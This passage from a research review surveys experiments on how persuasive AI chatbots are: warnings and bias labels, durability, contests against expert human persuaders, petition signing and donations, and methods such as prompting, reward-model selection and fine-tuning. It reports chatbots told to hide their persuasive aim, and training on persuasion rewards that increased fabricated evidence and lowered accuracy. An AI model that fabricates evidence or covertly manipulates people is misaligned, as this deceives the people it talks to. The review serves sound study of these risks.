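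The researchers tested the warning on 3,208 Americans in two experiments. In the first, GPT-4.1 argued about housing policy. In the second, Grok 4.5 argued about one of 15 political questions, and some participants also learned which side it would take. Across both experiments, the warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48.1% (95% interval 36.8% to 59.5%). Knowing which side the chatbot would argue made no significant difference. General trust in generative AI fell by less than one point on a 100-point scale, a drop that could easily be due to chance.

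The percentage is less certain than its interval suggests. Neither experiment had a group that skipped the persuasive conversation, so some of the change among unwarned participants may have been the ordinary drift towards milder answers. If so, the warning removed more than 48% of the actual persuasion, because it wouldn't stop that drift. But people who have just read a warning may guess that the researchers hope to see them resist, and answer accordingly. The warning reduced the change in opinion by only about 2 points on a 100-point scale when the researchers pooled the results that way. They also showed it immediately before the conversation, whereas someone who reads it once when signing up for a chatbot might forget it within a week.

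Suspicion of political bias has a similar effect. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), ChatGPT talked to 2,144 Americans about an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Before the conversation, some participants read that the model's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. A stronger version added true facts about the political donations and statements of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a photograph of him beside Donald Trump or the Democrat Nancy Pelosi, whichever the participant was likely to mind more.

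Without any message, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the stronger message it fell by only 0.86 points, or 28% less (interval 16% to 40%). The share of people who gave up the belief entirely was 34.4% without a message and 22.1% with the stronger one. Republicans and Democrats reacted similarly.

The transcripts suggest how this happened. People who had read the stronger message wrote more and argued back more. The researchers had expected that these people might stop making an effort or dismiss the chatbot's arguments, but they found little sign of either.

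A milder notice, which told participants that AI systems may be biased despite their designers' efforts, made almost no difference. This is puzzling given Orchinik and Rand's result, because their general warning didn't name a side either. But their warning did raise the possibility that somebody had set the chatbot up to persuade, and people may resist deliberate persuasion more than unintended bias. This is only a guess, since the two experiments also used different topics.

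Research on labels fits the guess. In *Slapping an AI generated label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026), more than 1,500 Americans read messages about public policy. Labelling the messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive, even though most participants believed the label. These were single written messages rather than conversations, but in the conspiracy trial, presenting the chatbot as a human expert also made no difference. People seem to care little about whether they are talking to a machine, and somewhat more about whether it has an agenda.

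Such resistance also protects mistaken beliefs. The chatbot in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment was instructed to be truthful, and the bias messages made it less effective at correcting errors. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing that a chatbot was meant to persuade reduced its influence, even though 95.7% of its claims passed the researchers' accuracy threshold. Nobody has yet shown that warnings make people better at telling good arguments from bad ones.

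### How long the change lasts

Most of these experiments measured opinions only immediately after the conversation. Costello, Pennycook and Rand surveyed their participants again after 10 days and after two months, and found that the effect hadn't faded significantly at either point. About 14% of participants didn't complete the follow-up, but even if all of them had returned to their original belief, the effect would have been 12.7 points.

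Opinions about policy seem to fade faster. In the experiment on college fees in the previous section, only 5 of the original 13 points (38%) remained after five weeks. Velez and colleagues had a chatbot present social media favourably to some users of their platform, which moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations. Three weeks later the effect was 0.101, or 60% of the original. At that rate about 43% would remain after five weeks, close to the college-fees result. Both estimates are imprecise, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

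One explanation for the difference is that a conspiracy theory makes factual claims. It's hard to unlearn that a key piece of evidence was fake, but people who hear a good argument for lower college fees will go on hearing the other side.

### Paid attention

Because a survey experiment arranges the conversation, it can show how a chatbot affects someone who has agreed to discuss the minimum wage for several minutes, but not how many people would ever choose to do so. Orchinik and Rand required at least three exchanges, and in their second experiment about 10% of participants dropped out after being assigned to a group, even though they were being paid to stay. Outside a survey, anyone who gets bored can close the window or change the subject.

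Payment may also attract unusual people. When Velez and colleagues had chatbots argue with Prolific users about basic income, one conversation moved attitudes by 0.56 standard deviations with the model DeepSeek V3.2 and by 0.82 with Claude Sonnet 5. Among the registered voters they had recruited by email, the effect was 0.36. People who regularly take surveys may read more carefully or be more willing to reconsider. But the voters had also answered a question about basic income every week for almost two months, which may have settled their views.

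Participants in these survey experiments talk only once with an unfamiliar chatbot, so the experiments could miss the extra influence that Kirk and colleagues expect a chatbot to have in a long relationship.

Participants can usually tell what the experiment is about. In the study by Velez and colleagues, people in the openly persuasive conversation were far more likely than the control group to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them. Lin and colleagues' participants knew in advance that it would try, which Nature Asia gives as a reason to doubt that the effects would be the same in a real campaign. It is hard to predict which way this awareness skews the results. Some people may report a change of mind to please the researchers. Others may resist because they can see that the chatbot is trying to persuade them, as Orchinik and Rand's warned participants seem to have done.

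Politeness can't easily explain the conspiracy results, since few people would keep up a pretence for two months to please a researcher. Politeness is a more serious worry in studies that ask about a policy only once, a minute after the chatbot has finished arguing. One check is whether people will also sign or pay for something, which Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*.

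## Contests with human experts, and effects on what people do

If a chatbot shifts opinion by ten points, a person typing in the same chat window might do so too. To compare them, researchers have had people and chatbots argue for the same things to similar audiences. Until recently, the results suggested that the two were about equally persuasive.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants. On average, AI was more persuasive than humans by 0.02 standard deviations (95% interval −0.05 to 0.09), which is indistinguishable from zero. The 12 estimates varied a lot. Seven came from single written messages rather than conversations, and five came from models that were already old, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which date from 2022 or earlier.

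In three of the seven studies, the AI held a conversation. One was the election study by Chen and colleagues, and the other two compared AI with people in live chats. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another participant or GPT-4 on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, politics and other personal details. GPT-4 did not measurably outperform the human opponents without these details. When GPT-4 had them, the odds that a participant would end up agreeing more with the opponent's side were 81% higher (interval 26% to 161%) than with a human opponent who had no such details.

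The original article also reported that personalised GPT-4 beat plain GPT-4. In an *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) reran that comparison and found that the difference could be due to chance (P = 0.07). The study therefore shows that personalised GPT-4 beat ordinary people, but not that personalisation was the reason.

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave participants a quiz of ten questions with two options each and paid them for correct answers. A chat partner, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned a bonus for succeeding, pushed them towards the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Participants followed Claude's advice 67.5% of the time and the humans' advice 59.9% of the time.

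Claude's lead over human persuaders was larger when it was misleading people. People who took the quiz alone got 70% of the questions right. Accuracy rose to 82% when Claude argued for the right answer and to 78% when a human did. It fell to 55% when Claude argued for the wrong answer and to 62% when a human did. Claude's overall lead started at about 13 points and shrank by roughly a point with each further question, mainly because people became harder to mislead. DeepSeek v3, tested later against the same human results, had no significant overall lead.

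A contest against better-trained opponents was also close. *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1, an open model from 2024, in 100 written debates against 20 experienced debaters. Independent raters judged the model the winner 51.2% of the time, and it ranked sixth of the 21 contestants.

### Debaters, canvassers and tournament winners

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran a much larger contest with newer models and stronger opponents. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people between October 2025 and May 2026. The first three measured opinions on ten British policy questions on a 100-point scale, and included a control group that chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. Software matched each participant with an AI or a human on arrival,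 and the researchers did not tell participants which they had. The researchers prompted the AI models, which included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, to persuade with information, the strategy that had worked best in earlier tests.

The researchers sought out skilled human persuaders. They ran a three-week knockout tournament in which 1,154 ordinary people held 9,475 persuasive conversations, and invited roughly the top tenth to compete against AI. They recruited professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policy positions they expected to argue best, and the other human groups argued for the same ones.

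All the experts had a financial incentive to be persuasive. The four best persuaders in each group won between £250 and £1,000, and the tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, based on how they compared with AI.

| Human persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Preparation | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
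| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 | 4 days' notice, 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 3 weeks' notice, 8 paid hours of research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | £30 | 6 weeks' notice, 16 paid hours of research, 7 hours of practice | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI moved opinions by about 13 points on average and beat every group. Its lead over the uncoached debaters has a 95% interval of 3.1 to 6.1 points. The last row of the table differs slightly because it includes only the AI models from the coached debaters' own experiment. In that comparison, the debaters trailed AI by 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 after it.

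Even the best individual persuaders don't seem to have outperformed AI. The researchers estimated each person's effect in the first two experiments, using a method that pulls uncertain scores towards the group's average. The highest score was 9.9 points, for a coached debater, which was 4.0 points below AI. Most people held too few conversations for a precise individual score (ordinary persuaders averaged about eight), but a separate analysis without this adjustment also found no sign of anyone reliably better than AI. Among participants who began opposed to the position being argued, 48% of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders.

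### Holding AI to human speed and length

In a typed conversation, AI can write longer replies than a person can, and much faster. The models averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Hackenburg and colleagues tried to close the gap first by coaching the humans and then by slowing the AI.

For the coaching, 43 debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI. The tool also showed them how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written in their place at any point. The debaters then wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable factual claims. Their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance (interval −0.5 to 2.5).

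To slow the AI, the researchers delayed its replies by about 92 seconds on average and told it to write messages as short as the debaters'. Models follow such instructions loosely, so the researchers set a new target length each day:

target = (E − p × M) ÷ (1 − p)

Here E is the average length they wanted, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of planned conversations completed. If the goal is 51 words and the model has averaged 60 over the first half of its conversations, the next target is (51 − 0.5 × 60) ÷ 0.5 = 42 words, which would bring the final average to 51.

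Under these limits, the AI's estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. The unrestricted AI in the same experiment moved opinions 4.2 points further than the restricted one.

This suggests that AI beat the experts mainly by writing more, and faster, rather than by understanding people better. The restricted AI only tied with the coached debaters, even though it may still have written slightly more. Its conversations averaged 6.4 turns at 55 words a message, or roughly 350 words, while the debaters' averaged 4.7 turns at 59 words a message, or roughly 280.

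Participants' ratings fit this explanation. With the limits in place, their ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned both fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. Ratings of how well the AI understood them and how enjoyable it was fell by about half as much. The number of checkable claims per conversation dropped from about 37 to 12. Across all the human and AI groups, those that made more claims persuaded more. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, they found no significant difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans.

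However, the researchers changed speed and length together, so we can't tell from the experiment which mattered more. They also didn't randomly assign the number of claims, so something else that comes with long replies may explain part of the effect. Liu and colleagues had suggested that Claude's lead in the quiz came partly from its extreme language, with words like "completely" and "totally". But in the newer contest, AI won even though it used fewer such words than the humans did.

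The result may help explain the earlier draws. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, less than its human opponents wrote, and without personal details about them it wasn't clearly more persuasive. In the quiz, Claude wrote about 70 words per question and the humans wrote 14. But length can't be the only factor, because DeepSeek wrote 51 and barely beat the humans.

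Most chatbots already reply at length, so operators may have little left to gain from asking for longer messages.

### How much remains months later

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 participants from the opinion experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. AI's lead was now 1.5 points.

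About 14% of AI's effect therefore survived, which is more than would be expected if the effect faded at a constant rate. In their study of 19 models, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. If the effect kept fading at that rate, about 1% would remain after five months. The two studies used different models and questions, but together they suggest that most of the change disappears quickly and a small part lasts much longer.

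### Raising money for charity

In the fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether AI was also better than humans at getting people to act. They worked with AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had collected £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants talked with one of 18 of the firm's canvassers, with Claude Opus 4.6, or with an AI about an unrelated topic. They then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Claude was instructed to explain in concrete terms what a donation would achieve.

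Compared with the control group, people gave 21.3p more after talking to Claude and 6.6p more after talking to a canvasser, so Claude raised more than three times as much extra money. That ratio is uncertain because the interval for the canvassers runs from 1.5p to 11.6p. The difference of 14.7p is much more certain (11.3p to 18.1p). More people gave something after talking to Claude, and those who gave also gave more. People also rated Claude as more empathetic than the canvassers.

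When the researchers offered the same people a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on donations. This matters to most charities because they would like donors to give again.

Conversation seems to matter here. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) compared short written appeals by GPT-4.5 with appeals by human writers, in two experiments with 1,300 people in total. Participants could divide a 10-cent bonus between themselves and six charities. The AI could only send single messages, and its appeals raised only slightly more than the human ones, even though the human writers were behavioural scientists and members of the public rather than professional fundraisers.

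### Signing petitions

Before the charity contest, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether chatbots could get people to take political action. Their two experiments, in September 2025 and March 2026, collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 British adults. Both measured AI's effect against an unrelated conversation, not against human persuaders.

Each participant talked with a chatbot about a real petition, for example to protect trees, change the voting system or lift the ban on work for asylum seekers. The chatbot's instructions were to get them to sign without revealing that this was its aim. To sign, people had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition. The researchers counted only those who completed every step.

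In the first experiment, the conversation raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points. Treated participants also gave the organisation about 8p more from their bonus. They clicked a button a few more times to earn money for the cause, but this effect depended largely on one petition, about child poverty. When given the chance to move the money they had raised to a different charity, they were 11.3 points more likely to leave it where it was.

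The second experiment compared eight strategies, and signing rose by 19.7 points on average. One strategy appealed to emotion, another had people plan when and how they would act, and another led them through a series of small commitments. Letting the chatbot choose from all the other strategies worked best, raising signing by 23.7 points. Giving people facts about the issue was the least successful strategy, but still raised signing by 16.2 points.

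### Why changing minds and prompting action can come apart

Giving facts about the issue was among the best ways to change people's opinions of a petition but the worst of the eight ways to get them to sign it. Similarly, in the first experiment, prompts to give information about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a varied set of other prompts, but had almost the same effect on signing (12 percentage points, compared with 13 for the other prompts).

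The researchers then checked whether the versions of the chatbot with larger effects on opinions also had larger effects on signing. In the first experiment, which tested 15 versions (five models with three kinds of prompt each), the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. Across the eight strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18. Neither correlation differed significantly from zero. Both are across chatbots rather than people, so they don't mean that individuals sign petitions regardless of what they believe.

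One likely reason is that the two effects occur in different people. The chatbots changed opinions mostly among participants who did not already support the petition, and increased signing mostly among those who did. Someone who has wanted to protect ancient woodland for years can't become much more supportive, but may never have got round to signing anything. They need a reason to sign now more than they need new facts. The facts may move a sceptic from disagreement to neutrality without making them want to sign.

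The lack of correlation is uncertain because the two correlations are based on only 15 and eight versions. Their approximate 95% intervals run from −0.48 to 0.55 and from −0.60 to 0.79, so a moderate positive relation could easily have gone undetected. The eight strategies also had fairly similar effects on signing, which makes any pattern harder to detect. Issue facts did poorly in both experiments, which is stronger evidence that opinions and actions respond to different things.

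This limits what opinion studies can show. They are still evidence that chatbots influence people, and the charity contest suggests that AI can beat professionals at prompting action as well as at changing minds. But researchers who rely on opinion studies may misjudge which model or prompt is most dangerous. Chen, Kalla and Le found that, of the leading models they tested, Claude changed policy views the most and Grok the least, although a test that counted signatures might rank them differently. The speed-and-length test also measured only opinions, so it doesn't show whether a slower, terser Claude would have raised less money for Save the Children.

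### Payment, medium and cost

All of these contests paid people to take part. The human persuaders had the same paid audience as the AI, so payment alone can't explain why they lost. It may still have favoured AI, whose advantage depended on people reading replies of almost 300 words. Someone reading casually on a phone might prefer 50. But money was not the only reason participants stayed. In the study of 19 models, they could leave after two turns with their full fee, and they stayed for seven on average.

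Using typed conversation is a more serious problem for the claim that AI beats experts. Debaters and canvassers usually speak, and a good canvasser can smile, pause or notice that someone is about to close the door. Offer-Westort, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Deep canvassing with automated conversational agents*, call in-person deep canvassing, a long and sympathetic conversation, the "gold standard" for lasting change on polarising topics. Hackenburg and colleagues also disabled pasting and stopped the human persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply, so a campaigner who normally pastes in prepared answers would be faster than these experts. Practice helped the debaters get used to the format, but they still typed more slowly than they talk.

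Speech would remove much of AI's speed advantage, since nobody can listen to 294 words in a second. It might also bring out human strengths, although Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text. Current voice systems can hold a long conversation. In *The Sound of Persuasion*, 4,300 people discussed politics by phone with lifelike AI voices, though the experiment compared male and female voices rather than AI and humans. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) found that job applicants interviewed by AI voice agents were 12% more likely to receive an offer. Interviewing is a different skill from persuasion, but it requires listening and responding to a stranger.

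The actions in these experiments also took little money or effort. Save the Children's donors had given AppcoUK an average of £36.50 each, while participants could give at most £1, from money they had only just received. Signing a petition takes a minute. People may agree to small requests like these partly because refusing would be more awkward, but that awkwardness is unlikely to get them vaccinated or make them pay a large bill.

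Humans did better than machines in the best evidence on a costlier action, repaying a debt, but that evidence is old. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied a Chinese lender that randomly assigned some overdue borrowers to automated callers for the first few days and others to human callers from the start. By the fifth day, the automated callers had collected 12 percentage points less of the overdue money than the human callers. The share of borrowers who promised to pay on the first call they answered was also 21 percentage points lower with automated callers, and those who did promise were less likely to keep their word. Human callers took over on the sixth day and soon made up most of the difference, but a gap of just under one percentage point remained a year later.

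Those AI callers, which the lender used in 2021 and 2022, followed scripts, sorted every answer into one of seven categories and spoke in an obviously synthetic voice. A current model would surely handle the conversation better, but Choi and colleagues think people may feel less bound by promises they make to a machine, and a better model might not change that. They also cite a 2019 experiment in which an AI sold loan renewals by phone as well as skilled staff did. When it began its calls by disclosing that it was an AI, its success rate fell by 80%. AI labels have made little difference in studies of opinions, but Save the Children's donors did not know whether they were talking to Claude or a canvasser, and might have given less if they had.

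## Experiments that change the tuning, instructions or settings

The contests with human experts mostly used chatbots as their developers released them, with a prompt added. To find out whether an operator could make the same chatbot more persuasive, researchers have to change its tuning, instructions or settings and measure the difference. Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study of 19 models did this on the largest scale.

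The researchers ran three experiments with British adults between December 2024 and May 2025. The study reports 76,977 participants, but 42,357 different people took part, many of them in more than one experiment. The conversations covered 707 political positions and lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. Software randomly assigned the model, one of eight persuasion prompts, and whether the chatbot received information about the participant. In the second and third experiments, it also assigned extra methods for making the chatbot persuasive. Varying these factors separately let the researchers estimate how much each one mattered.

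### Model size against post-training

The researchers measured a model's size by its training compute, the amount of calculation used to train the base model. They gave most of the open models the same conversational tuning, using 100,000 example conversations, so that differences between those models would come from the base model. The smallest model had 0.5 billion parameters, which are the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. It moved opinions by 1.2 points, while the largest, with 405 billion parameters, moved them by 8.7.

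Across all 17 models in this comparison, including commercial ones, persuasiveness rose by 1.59 points for every tenfold increase in compute (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). As a formula:

predicted gain = 1.59 × log₁₀(new compute ÷ old compute)

A hundredfold increase therefore predicts a gain of about 3.2 points, and a single extra point takes about 4.3 times the compute.

The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions 3.50 points further than the August 2024 version (interval 2.91 to 4.09). The researchers treat the two versions as differing only in post-training. By the formula, which adds 1.59 points for each tenfold increase in compute, a gain that large would take about 160 times the compute (10^(3.50 ÷ 1.59)).

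That multiple is very rough. The 3.50 figure includes conversations where the researchers had added their own method for choosing persuasive replies. Between the two versions as OpenAI released them, the gap was 3.15 points, equivalent to about 96 times the compute. The slope is also uncertain. Depending on where it falls within its interval, 3.50 points could be equivalent to anywhere from 44 to about 1,900 times the compute. Even at 44 times, a company would need a huge increase in compute to get the same gain from a bigger model.

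Among commercial models alone, size barely predicted persuasiveness. Each tenfold increase in compute was associated with a gain of 0.32 points (interval −1.18 to 1.85). By outside estimates, GPT-4.5 took more than five times as much compute as GPT-4o, and Grok 3 about 12 times as much, but both moved opinions less than the March version of GPT-4o did. Developers tune their models in different ways, which may hide the benefit of size.

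But only OpenAI knows exactly what it changed in GPT-4o, so the researchers also tuned models themselves.

### Training a chatbot to persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues tried two methods. The first was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. They trained open models on 9,270 highly persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This added only 0.26 points, which could easily be due to chance (interval −0.17 to 0.69).

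For the second method, the researchers trained a copy of GPT-4o as a reward model, using 56,283 earlier conversations, to predict how persuasive a reply would be given the conversation so far. At every turn, they used it to select the reply with the highest predicted persuasiveness from 12 candidates in the second experiment and 20 in the third.

On the two open models, selection added 2.32 points (interval 1.89 to 2.75) to an average effect of 7.3. The effect of the smaller model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, rose from about 6 points to about 9. Hackenburg and colleagues note that this made it at least as persuasive as the August version of GPT-4o, which took an estimated 50 times as much compute to train.

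| Model | Candidates per turn | Effect without selection (points) | Effect with selection (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 12 | 5.93 | 8.97 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 12 | 7.64 | 9.76 |
| GPT-3.5 | 12 | 8.38 | 8.09 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 12 | 8.55 | 8.40 |
| GPT-4.5 | 12 | 11.44 | 11.50 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 20 | 8.62 | 8.89 |
| Grok 3 | 20 | 9.05 | 9.66 |
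| GPT-4.5 | 20 | 10.51 | 11.78 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 20 | 11.76 | 12.74 |

GPT-4o chose the small model's replies, so the result shows that an 8-billion-parameter model can write very persuasive replies if a larger model selects them. It doesn't show that someone could get the same effect with only a laptop, since a smaller reward model might choose less well. But the researchers trained their reward model through a service that OpenAI sold to customers, so an operator would not have needed to build a large model.

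Commercial models gained much less, 0.63 points on average (interval 0.21 to 1.05). The researchers suggest that these models' replies to a given message are more alike, so the reward model has less to choose between. They also think their method understates how much selection could help, because all the candidates at each turn followed the same prompt. A reward model that could choose between a story, a statistic and a question might do better.

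Supervised fine-tuning did seem to work in a smaller study. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model modified to refuse fewer requests. They trained it first on conspiracy websites, which stopped it refusing to write persuasive text, and then on persuasive arguments. Finally, they used preference optimisation, training it on pairs of arguments to favour the more persuasive one. They had 835 Americans read texts on ten political issues, either neutral texts or texts from a single model.

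The texts written after the persuasion stage moved opinions 0.30 standard deviations further than those written after the conspiracy stage. Preference optimisation added only 0.03, perhaps because it reused the arguments from the previous stage. This experiment is weaker evidence than the 19-model study, partly because the baseline model had just been trained on conspiracy websites and may have argued badly. The texts from GPT-4 also moved opinions no further than the neutral ones, even though the researchers had instructed GPT-4 to persuade and given it information about each reader. Other experiments have found that AI-written messages move opinions, so something about these texts or this measure may have made persuasion hard to detect.

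### Instructions and facts

Hackenburg and colleagues also compared a basic system prompt, "Be as persuasive as you can", with seven others that each suggested a strategy. The most persuasive prompt told the model to give lots of facts and evidence. Across the three experiments, it moved opinions by 10.60 points, 27% more than the basic prompt's 8.34.

The table shows the results of the third experiment, which used only commercial models.

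| Strategy in the prompt | Difference from basic prompt (points) | Checkable claims per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Give many facts and pieces of evidence | +2.8 | 21.8 |
| Use any or none of the other strategies | +1.9 | 12.4 |
| Argue as politicians do in parliamentary debates | +1.2 | 12.8 |
| Basic prompt | 0 | 4.3 |
| Tell stories | −0.8 | 6.9 |
| Show that other people agree | −0.9 | 12.0 |
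| Appeal to the participant's moral values | −1.8 | 2.1 |
| Draw out the participant's views before arguing (deep canvassing) | −3.5 | 2.4 |

Prompts that produced more factual claims were usually more persuasive. Each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points of opinion change (interval 0.23 to 0.38). The researchers estimate that the number of claims explains 44% of the differences in persuasiveness among all the versions they tested, and 75% among commercial models.

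The number of claims clearly doesn't fully explain persuasion, though. Prompts telling the model to show that other people agreed produced almost three times as many claims as the basic prompt but persuaded people slightly less. Most of the reward model's effect must also have another cause, because it added only 1.15 claims per conversation with open models. At 0.30 points each, those claims would explain only about 0.35 of its 2.32-point gain. The reward model may have picked replies whose facts were more relevant or that answered participants' objections better.

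Deep canvassing works well for human campaigners, so its last place here is surprising. A chatbot that spends several of its few turns asking questions has less time to argue, and people may value being listened to less when the listener is a machine. The researchers point out that the result applies to these models' attempts at the strategy, not to the strategy in general.

The best prompt also depends on the model and the goal. In Chen, Kalla and Le's later test, a prompt to use facts made GPT-5 less persuasive. In the petition experiments, facts were the least effective way to get people to sign. An operator would have to test prompts on the model it uses and the outcome it wants, which is not difficult for a company with millions of users.

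### The cost in accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with web search to check 466,769 claims from the conversations. Its accuracy scores correlated at 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages. It rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not, but the changes that made chatbots more persuasive tended to make them less accurate.

With the facts-and-evidence prompt, 62% of the March GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts. Its share of accurate claims was also about 12.5 percentage points lower than that of the less persuasive August version. Selection by the reward model lowered the open models' accuracy by 2.2 points. Supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy by 4.9 points but added almost nothing to persuasion.

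False claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told the larger Llama model to use made-up information, it made slightly more false claims but did not become more persuasive (the estimate was 0.73 points lower, which could be chance). *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary from the UK AI Security Institute, where several of the researchers worked, suggests that a chatbot asked for ever more facts may run out of reliable ones and start using weaker material. If so, an operator could unintentionally make the chatbot less accurate by asking for more evidence.

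Training directly on changes in belief can increase fabrication much more. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained two small open models to act as prosecutors in historical trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Another language model played the juror and reported its probability of convicting after each of three turns. The training rewarded the prosecutor for raising that probability. The prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence, which made invented evidence easy to spot.

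When the juror started at a 10% probability of guilt, the 8-billion-parameter prosecutor raised it by 37 percentage points before training and by 86 afterwards. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The trained models also fabricated more when selling a house or advising on nutrition, which they had not been trained to do. Some of the fabrications were errors rather than deliberate deception, because the trained models had become worse at recognising their own inventions as false. The best remedy combined instructions about honest strategies with a penalty for dishonest ones and, for some models, a few honest examples to learn from.

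A real juror would probably be harder to convince than the simulated one, which was 96% sure of guilt on average by the end. Such high certainty suggests that the prosecutor had learned what works on that particular language model. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) compared simulated listeners with people and found that ordinary language models did not reproduce how people's beliefs change during a conversation. They scored 64 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for a human reference and 81 for a simulation that explicitly tracked its own beliefs.

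Better simulations could make training for persuasion much cheaper, because developers would need fewer human participants. Training methods are also improving. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) reports that rewarding a model for its progress at each turn works better than rewarding only the final result, though again with simulated listeners. Nobody has yet shown how much of these gains would carry over to people.

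### Personalisation and memory

Hackenburg and colleagues tested the common worry that chatbots will persuade by tailoring arguments to each individual, and found that personalisation added 0.43 points to persuasion on average (interval 0.22 to 0.64). They put the participant's initial opinion and reasons in the prompt, trained models on conversations that included personal details, and gave the details to the reward model. The later versions also used facts such as age, gender and party. None of the three methods added as much as one point.

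A chatbot without these details can still adapt to what a participant says during the conversation, so the experiment measured what the details add to that adaptation. Nine facts and a short explanation may also reveal much less about a person than a year of private messages.

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, tested personalisation over a longer period. They had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot received summaries of earlier conversations, and another group's received a profile based on a long questionnaire. The third group's chatbot started afresh each day.

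Participants noticed the personalisation, but it didn't make them feel closer to the chatbot. Closeness grew with each session at about the same rate in all three groups. People also came to see the chatbot as more competent and useful, whether or not it remembered them. Kirk and colleagues' argument about relationships predicts that memory should produce a growing gap, but there was no sign of this after five days. A gap could still appear over months, or with people who choose their own topics.

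On the first day, both personalised groups said they were less likely to follow the chatbot's advice than the group without personalisation, by about 0.35 and 0.41 standard deviations. The memory chatbot had no earlier conversations to draw on yet, but it had the same instructions to tailor its replies as the questionnaire chatbot, so the instructions alone may have put people off. Willingness to follow advice then rose in every group, and rose fastest in the questionnaire group, which had started lowest.

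Memory may have had some subtler effects. The number of personal details people revealed grew faster when the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. In a final task, people could accept a chatbot's ideas for using a household object. Those whose chatbot had a memory accepted slightly more of the plausible ideas but no more of the impossible ones. These results were exploratory and among many comparisons, so some may be due to chance.

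The repeated conversations seem to have mattered more than the personalisation, which fits the argument that influence can grow through frequent use. But every group talked to a chatbot, so some of the growth in closeness may have come from people getting used to the study. The chatbot also gave advice about people's own relationships and had no hidden position to promote, so the experiment can't show whether memory would help a chatbot change someone's politics.

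### Spoken conversation

In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) studied voice chatbots with 616 people, recruited to match the British population by sex and political affiliation. Most had a spoken conversation of up to 12 minutes with GPT-4o about whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough, and could interrupt it as they would a person. The control group recorded their own views without talking to it. The researchers told some versions of the chatbot to hold one side of the argument, but didn't tell any to persuade.

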